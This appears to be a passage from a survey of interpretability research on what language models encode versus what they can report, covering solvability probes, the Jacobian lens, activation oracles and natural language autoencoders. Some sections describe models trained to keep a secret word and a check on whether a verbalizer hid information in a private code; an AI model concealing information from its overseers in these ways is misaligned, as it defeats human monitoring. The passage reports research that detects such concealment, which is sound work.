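*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* applies probes both to what a model encodes and to what it says. The researchers used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170 when given a problem about counting licence plates with two different letters, where the two letters also had to be the same.

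They trained a knowledge probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and a verbalization probe to predict whether the model's response treated it as solvable. On the licence plate problem, the knowledge probe predicted "unsolvable" and the verbalization probe predicted "solvable". They compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also tried to change the models' behaviour by pushing activations along these directions.

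| Model | Knowledge probe (AUC) | Verbalization probe (AUC) | Cosine similarity | Did pushing change how often it called problems unsolvable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | No |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | Yes |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | No |

Three reasoning models had knowledge AUCs of 0.728 to 0.872 and verbalization AUCs of 0.902 to 0.937. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.349 to 0.609.

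The directions are distinct but related. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, and even Llama's figure is many times higher. Noise in training the probes would also make the directions differ somewhat. The similarity between two knowledge probes trained on different problems would be a useful comparison.

The researchers also told the models that a problem was very likely unsolvable. On unsolvable problems, this changed only the verbalization probe's verdict in 27% to 55% of cases, and only the knowledge probe's verdict in 8% to 13%. They conclude that such hints mainly affect what a model says, not what it knows. However, the training may have caused some of this difference. They trained both probes on responses to several prompts. A problem's true solvability doesn't depend on the prompt, but the model's verdict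 can, so training favored a knowledge probe that ignored differences between prompts.

The knowledge scores may also be somewhat too high. One prompt, which said that the problem probably contained a contradiction or lacked information, appeared only with unsolvable problems, so a probe could have learned to recognise that prompt. The paper gives no text-only baseline, although deleting a condition or adding a contradiction can leave traces in the wording. The results show that the activations contain information about solvability, but not how much of it comes from the model's own assessment of the problem.

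### Information the model never uses

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers can change the activation along the probe's direction. In the solvability study, they added a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + m\,\alpha\,w$$

Here $w$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\alpha$ is the average size of the activations at that layer, and $m$ sets the strength.

In Qwen3 4B, strong pushes along the verbalization direction, or along the verbalization and knowledge directions combined, raised the share of solvable problems that the model called unsolvable from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. When the researchers pushed only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable, the model raised far fewer false alarms and still recognised more of the unsolvable problems. Pushing along both directions worked best in Qwen3 4B, while the knowledge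 direction alone was enough in the larger Qwen model.

This doesn't fully show that Qwen uses its own knowledge of solvability. The probe decided when to push, so the improvement could come from the probe acting as an outside detector that triggers a refusal at the right moments. A comparison with random pushes of the same size would show whether these directions matter.

In Llama and Gemma, the same intervention moved the activations as intended, but no strength detectably changed how often the models called a problem unsolvable. Gemma's knowledge probe had an AUC of 0.814, so the information was in the activations, but the model didn't seem to use that direction when deciding whether to answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* also cites Sanyal and colleagues (2025), who found a direction for a model's belief about solvability and could move activations along it without changing the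 final answers.

Researchers can also remove a direction, leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing the direction that encodes it from the activations. If this changes the model's behaviour more than removing a random direction does, the model was probably using the information. If nothing changes, the model may not use it, or may have another copy elsewhere. In a version of this test, Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) erased the part of the activations that distinguished questions a text could answer from questions it couldn't, and the models became worse at declining to answer.

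The direction that best predicts a label may not affect the output. Lavi and colleagues (2026) therefore chose directions for answerability by how strongly they changed the model's tendency to abstain, rather than by how well they classified questions. They could then use these directions to control abstention directly. Another approach, the Jacobian lens, starts from directions that make a model more likely to say particular words. Researchers can swap one of these directions for another and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

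## Testing whether knowledge is in a form the model can report

Probes don't show whether the model could put what they find into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, tests this. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. If the pattern for "nurse" is strong while the model reads the letter to the landlord, the model holds her profession in a form it could use in an answer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

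### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the layers in between did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens works only if the direction that stands for "nurse" at layer $\ell$ still stands for "nurse" at the final layer. This is roughly true in the upper layers, because each layer only adds to the running total. In lower layers, the model encodes the same concept along different directions, and the logit lens returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

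The J-lens corrects for this by measuring what the layers in between do. If someone changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ by a small amount $\delta$, the final residual stream changes at that token and at every later token $t'$. For small changes the effect is proportional:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction, $D_{t,t'}$ for short, is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the final stream moves when each number in the earlier activation moves. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and averaged over passages, starting positions and later positions:

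$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\geq t} D^{(p)}_{t,t'}$$

Here $p$ labels the passage and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum. The lens then replaces everything above layer $\ell$ with this one matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The result at each layer is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and researchers read the top few entries.

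Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts separates a word the model is ready to say from one it is about to say. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model works out that the animal is a spider and answers "8". A stronger spider pattern here mainly raises the score of "8", so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would tie the pattern to "8". In a text about gardens or horror films, the same pattern would raise other words. Across all these contexts, the pattern makes "spider" more likely at some point, and the average keeps that shared effect while the rest largely cancels. Averaging over later positions matters too, because a model may be ready to mention the writer's job three sentences from now even though the next word has to be "was".

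An older alternative, the tuned lens, also fits one linear map per layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model reaches "red" by way of Mars, the J-lens lists "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens lists "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was large on tasks such as planning a rhyme but modest on two-step factual questions, so the logit lens alone will still show much of the same content in the upper layers.

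The J-lens returns noise in roughly the first third of the model. These layers may not yet contain anything the model could report, or one average matrix may be too crude a summary of the many layers that follow. An experiment that doesn't use the lens gives some support to the idea that the model itself changes at that depth. The researchers gave Sonnet a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way up, it was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This suggests the boundary is real, but the early layers could still contain reportable information that the J-lens misses.

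### Reading the list

The lens often lists words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" higher up. In another test, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. At the word "is", before the model had begun to reply, the lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a dose of 1,000 mg, it listed "safe". A comparable finding for the landlord letter would be "nurse" appearing near the top of the list somewhere after "ward".

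That finding would still need careful interpretation, because related words tend to appear in the lens together. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With 80-word lists from a single category, nearly the whole category ranked among the top 25 entries within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. "Nurse" could therefore appear after "ward" because the model is representing hospitals in general, with "doctor" and "patient" ranked just as high. The lens entries also don't show how the words relate to each other, so they can't distinguish a writer who is a nurse from one who is complaining about a nurse.

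Nor can the J-lens name anything that takes more than one token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries and "blackmail" as "black", so a job title that the tokenizer splits might leave only a fragment. The researchers tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, then averaged the activations at the point where it would come next. The direction for word $w$ is

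$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for that word, $\mu$ is the average over all the words, $\Sigma$ measures how activations vary in general and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula favours directions that distinguish the moment before $w$ from other moments, and discounts those along which activations vary anyway. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but it answered "German" after the researchers swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven. Swapping the first fragments of the names in the ordinary J-lens could not do this. The template lens recovered words of one to four tokens about equally well, though like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

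### Swapping one word for another

A word in the list might only mirror a decision that the model makes elsewhere. To find out, the researchers exchange two words inside the activation and leave the rest alone. Each word has a J-lens vector, the direction in the activations that the lens associates with it. If $V$ contains the vectors for the two words, the swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

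Here $V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amount of each word in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. For example, an activation with five units of "soccer" and one of "rugby" ends up with one of "soccer" and five of "rugby".

When Sonnet had to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. Swapping it with "rugby" led the model to say that it had been thinking of rugby. In a variant of the concept injection experiments, the researchers added the vector for "lightning" only while the model read the user's message. The model later reported a thought about lightning but didn't use the word earlier in its reply. So the vector made the concept available for the model to mention when relevant, rather than making it say "lightning" immediately.

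Swaps also change answers that never contain the swapped word. On the question about legs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the middle-step swap worked because the "spider" vector contains a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

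Several processes can use the same vector. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions. The model then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. In the full results, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with small numbers.

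### How little of an activation a report depends on

There are more J-lens vectors than there are numbers in an activation, so some mixture of them can reproduce almost any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of combinations that use only a small number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They split each activation into a J-space part, which is the closest such combination, and a remainder. They estimate that the J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

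To see which part matters for reports, they needed concept vectors that did not come from the lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of such a vector, built from 16 J-lens vectors, held a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. They then repeated the naming experiment with each part, scaled to the same size.

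For the two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken middle step by averaging activations over prompts that imply the step in different ways. The J-space part of these vectors held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: target among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: target is the top output |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
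| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect came through the J-space. Changing the remainder at one layer can lead later layers to work out the new concept and write it into the J-space, which then leads to the answer. When the researchers held the relevant J-space content at its original values, the effect nearly disappeared.

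The naming result follows partly from the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so these should change the model's words more than the leftovers do. The two-step result is harder to dismiss, because the swapped concept is an intermediate step, not the word the model outputs. Together, the results are strong evidence that, in these tasks, the model reports and reasons from a small part of what it encodes about a concept.

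This does not show that the model cannot report the other 93%, because the figure is a share of variance and does not measure how many facts each part contains. The remainder of the vector for "bread" is still part of how the model represents bread, which it can discuss at length. Some of that remainder may carry the same information as the reportable part in another format, and some may carry grammar or bookkeeping that the model would not need to answer questions about bread.

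Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic released code for the method, and the website Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readouts for open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. An earlier study by Li and colleagues also used the logit lens to find the middle step of a two-step question and changed the answer by altering that step.

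### When the model uses a fact without consulting the reportable form

Two experiments address whether a model can use information that it isn't drawing on for its reports. In the first, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish that never names the language, then either named the language, answered a question that depends on it, continued the passage, or said whether the passage switches language partway through. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" throughout the question.

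The model now said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave "Bonjour" for "hello". But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" ranked high in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so the label was available in all of them, but only some depended on it.

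The second experiment used text with line breaks at a fixed width. To continue such text correctly, a model has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line. Sonnet broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens as it did. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage and the model answered "46". After a swap that turned the forties into the sixties, it answered "65". The researchers also asked for the first letter of the number, which the model has to work out without stating the number itself. It answered "F", for forty-six, and "S" after the swap.

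| Task | Is the language or count in the lens? | Does a swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of the length | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text with line breaks | No | No |

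The pattern held across eight passages in the language test and eleven in the line-length test. These samples are small, but the effects were close to all or nothing.

Each experiment has a weakness that the other lacks. In the Spanish test, the researchers changed activations only at the question, so the model could still rely on the Spanish text in the passage. The result shows that continuing the passage doesn't depend on the label "Spanish" at the question, but not that the model would ignore a label changed at every position. In the line-length test, the swap covered every position, but exchanging two amounts that are both near zero changes almost nothing, so the unchanged line breaks are unsurprising. The more informative result from that test is that the model performed the task correctly with no count in the lens.

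By the definitions used here, the line length is unexpressed but verbalizable, since the model states it when asked. The process that places the line breaks uses the count in some form that the J-lens doesn't detect, and the model's ability to say "46" is no evidence that it could describe how it decides where a line ends. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite earlier Anthropic work on arithmetic, which similarly found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the sum.

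So a model can be able to report a fact when asked but unable to report the process that uses it. Suppose the model advises the nurse to pay on the day after payday, and says "nurse" when asked about her job. Both statements may be right and still draw on different copies of the information. If a tester swapped "nurse" for "teacher" and the answer about her job changed but the advice didn't, the advice might still depend on her profession through a route the swap didn't affect.

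### What absence from the J-space means

A model may still be able to verbalize something that is outside the J-space. Line length, like many properties of a text, was outside it until someone asked. When Sonnet only had to predict the next word of a passage in the past tense, its prediction was in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When Sonnet was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared and the model could answer.

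Gurnee and colleagues also measured both forms of such information at once. They trained probes for four properties, including verb tense and programming language, and removed each probe's J-space part. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations but left "past" far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python raised "python" in the lens's ranking but barely moved the probe that responds to real Python. The model can therefore encode text as having a property, or have the property's name ready, without doing the other.

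To argue from the J-lens that information is latent, a tester would need to show that it stays out of the J-space *while someone is asking for it* and that the model then fails to report it. Even then, there could be other explanations. The concept may have no single-token name, or it may be present only in layers where the lens doesn't work. The model may also represent it along a direction that doesn't match the token's vector. The researchers offer this last explanation for the failed swaps with small numbers, which the model can obviously say. Their other explanation is that the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space.

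To explore which tasks draw on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token across a band of layers, keeping those for words the model was likely to output next. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku model. It hardly affected the model's performance at answering multiple-choice questions, judging the mood of a text or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, probably because the text then held the intermediate results that the J-space otherwise would.

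The proposed rule is that flexible tasks use the J-space and automatic ones do not. The rule is incomplete, and the researchers say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will be flexible or automatic. They also suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't depend on the J-space, but then the rule would be true by definition and would predict nothing.

One of their own experiments shows how hard such predictions are. They gave the model a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space's range had almost no effect when the model was asked to name the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Few people would have guessed that the model needs the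 early copy more to avoid a word than to say it. So if a tester removes a concept at one depth and the model still reports correctly, that doesn't show the concept was unused there.

### One fact in two places

A model can also store two copies of the same fact but be able to use only one of them to answer a direct question. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, showed this in the open model Qwen3-32B, using descriptions of people. Each of their 10,000 prompts described eight characters, with four sentences per character that implied a trait such as patience or bravery. At the end of each sentence, a probe could identify the current character's trait almost perfectly, and it could also identify the previous character's trait.

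The model encodes information about the current character and the previous character along different directions. If the text says that Alice is tall and then that Bob is cool, the model encodes "the current character is tall" at the words about Alice and "the previous character was tall" at the words about Bob. The probe's weights for the two were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so a probe trained only on the first form would miss the second.

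To find out what each copy does, the researchers transferred activations from a prompt in which Alice was tall to one in which she was funny. The question in both was whether the list contained anyone tall. Transferring the activations at Alice's words pushed the answer towards yes. Transferring those at Bob's words had almost no effect, although they encoded that the previous character was tall. The result was the same when the model had to name the tall character.

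However, changing the copy at Bob's words did alter the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" In a different test, the model had to say whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. When the researchers changed the activation at "cool" to represent the previous character as uncool, the model became more likely to report a conflict. While warning against over-anthropomorphizing, Bogdan and Lindsey compare this to blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual system can point to objects they say they cannot see.

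This is among the clearest evidence that a model can use encoded information that its answers to direct questions don't use. But Alice's height is still verbalizable, because the model can answer from the first copy. It can't answer from the second copy, at least for the kinds of question they tried. They didn't use the J-lens, so their results also don't show whether the second copy lies outside the J-space.

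A model could be unable to report a fact if it had nowhere else to store it. The researchers tried to create this situation with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which one word, "food", has to carry two relationships. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at saying who did what, and much larger open models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each relationship had its own sentence. A model that stored one relationship per word and guessed the other would score 75%, so even that score would not show success.

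Nobody showed that the models had encoded both relationships, so these failures don't demonstrate latent knowledge. They also aren't permanent, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly. A model that can write out its reasoning will often split the sentence in two, which gives each relationship its own place in the text.

### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, from which all the other systems can read it. People can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does a similar job in Claude.

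Besides the swaps, the paper cites evidence from the model's wiring. In the network's middle layers, the part that processes one position at a time amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. Certain attention heads specialise in passing J-space content from one token to another. Switching off the top 1% of them cut reports of injected thoughts from 54% to 9% of trials, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the reports.

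Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the result a landmark but list several differences from the brain. They wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The experiment with blended country names, which Anthropic added after their first draft, partly provides that evidence. They also thought 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Later tests with lists of unrelated words found that the J-space held only about six at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Two differences remain. The J-space shares its units with everything else the model encodes, whereas the theory predicts dedicated neurons, and a transformer has no loops within a single pass to sustain a thought.

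In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared machinery that controls which representations enter and what they affect. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace, including specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast. They find the evidence strong for the weakest claim and suggestive for a unified stream. The modules are the least certain part, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence for clearly separate ones.

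The two commentaries disagree more about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether Claude has any experience, because access to information may not be enough for experience. One experiment shows why Claude's testimony doesn't settle the question. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space content, Claude's descriptions of its experience became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of what an imagined person was feeling. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general.

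Deciding whether a model can report a fact requires only the weakest of the three claims, but Butlin and colleagues raise a problem that affects even that claim. If the model has a true set of accessible representations, there is no reason for it to match a tokenizer's vocabulary, which has separate entries for "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien" and may have none for "sheepdog". The J-space would then only approximate the true set, with some directions wrongly included and others missing. Gurnee and colleagues found a hint of this in their data. In the early part of the J-space's range, the autoencoder features most closely aligned with it were amplified even more strongly than the J-lens vectors, which suggests that those features are closer to the representations the model uses.

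## Translating activations into sentences with a second model

The J-lens lists single words, but a verbalizer describes activations in sentences, which can also show how the words relate. There are two main designs. An *activation oracle* answers a question about an activation, such as "What does the writer do for a living?" A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) takes only an activation and writes a description of it, and a second model then has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both designs produce fluent text even when it is wrong.

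### Activation oracles

The simplest verbalizer is a copy of the model with no additional training. In Patchscopes, researchers insert a middle-layer activation into the copy while it processes a prompt, then let it continue the text. The results are unreliable because the copy was never trained on activations inserted this way. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) therefore trains the copy to read activations.

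Their training data came from conversations in which an instruction shaped the reply. In one, the model is told to be a pirate, the user asks what colour the sky is, and the model replies, "It be blue, matey!" OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about each conversation, such as "What is the model's goal?" and "To sail the Seven Seas." The copy learned to produce the answer from the activations and the question. The dataset had 16,732 examples. For part of the training, the researchers left out the instruction's activations, because the copy could have read the word "pirate" directly from them. It then had to rely on traces of the instruction in the activations for the question about the sky.

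Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a task that needs no labels, which is to predict up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early layer the researchers add the target model's activations there:

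$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is the target's activation, $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, and the bars denote length. The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ but rescales it to a length typical of the oracle's own activations.

The researchers trained their oracles only on activations from models without secrets, then tested them on the secret-keeping models described earlier. While a target model was refusing to reveal its secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method and 7% for the best text-only method. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59, slightly above the best white-box method (52) but far below the best text-only one (97).

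Early oracles often gave vague or invented answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly blame the LatentQA questions, many of which they think can't be answered from the activations, so that training rewards guessing. For their replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. This raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Reading five neighbouring layers at once, along with some smaller changes, raised it to 0.435.

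Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on specific tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. Oracles are attractive because they can answer a new question without a new labelled dataset.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle takes questions whose answers researchers already know, and they rarely know what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a training signal that needs no answers. A verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

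$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which falls short of 1 by the remaining error relative to the overall spread of the activations:

$$1 - \text{FVE} = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average.

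Both parts start as copies of the target model, except that the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Plain copies write nonsense, so the researchers first give them a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After that, each training step works as follows:

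1. The researchers draw a batch of activations, mostly from ordinary text.
2. The verbalizer samples descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each description.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start.
5. Ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's output closer to the original activations.

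The finished NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore checked whether the finished verbalizers had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did only slightly worse. This suggests that most of the information it uses must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

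These figures are also a reason to interpret the descriptions cautiously. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to imitate summaries of a text, and such descriptions already recover about a third of the variance, so an NLA can recover a large share of it by describing what the model has just read. The final descriptions still leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so if a description doesn't mention "nurse", that is weak evidence that the activation doesn't encode it.

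### Changing a planned rhyme

Researchers can also test an NLA's descriptions, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Earlier research had found that Haiku 3.5 plans this rhyme in advance.

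The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The change worked about half the time. Other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where the earlier research had located the plan.

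A vector built from text full of mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, although the edit didn't mention any number that it could output. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

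### Choosing between the two

An oracle suits a tester who already has a specific question, especially one with a short list of possible answers, while an NLA is better for finding out what to ask. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. It is hard to think of a question they could have asked an oracle that would have led them to those examples.

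A question can mislead an oracle. "Is the writer a nurse?" suggests an answer that fits the letter, whereas an NLA that mentions nursing does so without a hint. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points. But an NLA may never mention what a tester wants to know. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai wrote questions about stories that a small model was going to write. NLA descriptions of the prompts contained no answer to over 95% of the questions.

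Oracles also take less compute than NLAs. Karvonen's team trained one for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours. The NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so using it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

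A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own. If it can recover "ward" and "handover" from an activation, it can work out that the writer is a nurse even if the target never did. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* shows that this can inflate test scores. In a common benchmark, the target reads about a country, for example, and the verbalizer must name the country's currency. The LatentQA method, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, was right 64% of the time on average over six such tasks. The same model also scored 64% when it received the text and no activations. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama answering from the reconstruction also scored 64%.

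A fair test needs facts that the target knows, that the text doesn't contain and that the verbalizer couldn't know or guess. The researchers built such a test, PersonaQA, by inventing people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then asked the verbalizer about the attributes. Because a name can hint at a country or a cuisine, there are three versions of the test. In the first, the attributes suit the names. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, so guesses from names fail. In the third, the names and attributes are made up.

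The LatentQA method scored 72% on home countries in the first version, 3% in the second and zero in the third. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones. The answers came from the verbalizers' own associations with each name rather than from what the target had learned.

The researchers also varied which of the two models had learned the made-up facts. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

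| Which model had learned the made-up facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA method |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Target and verbalizer | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

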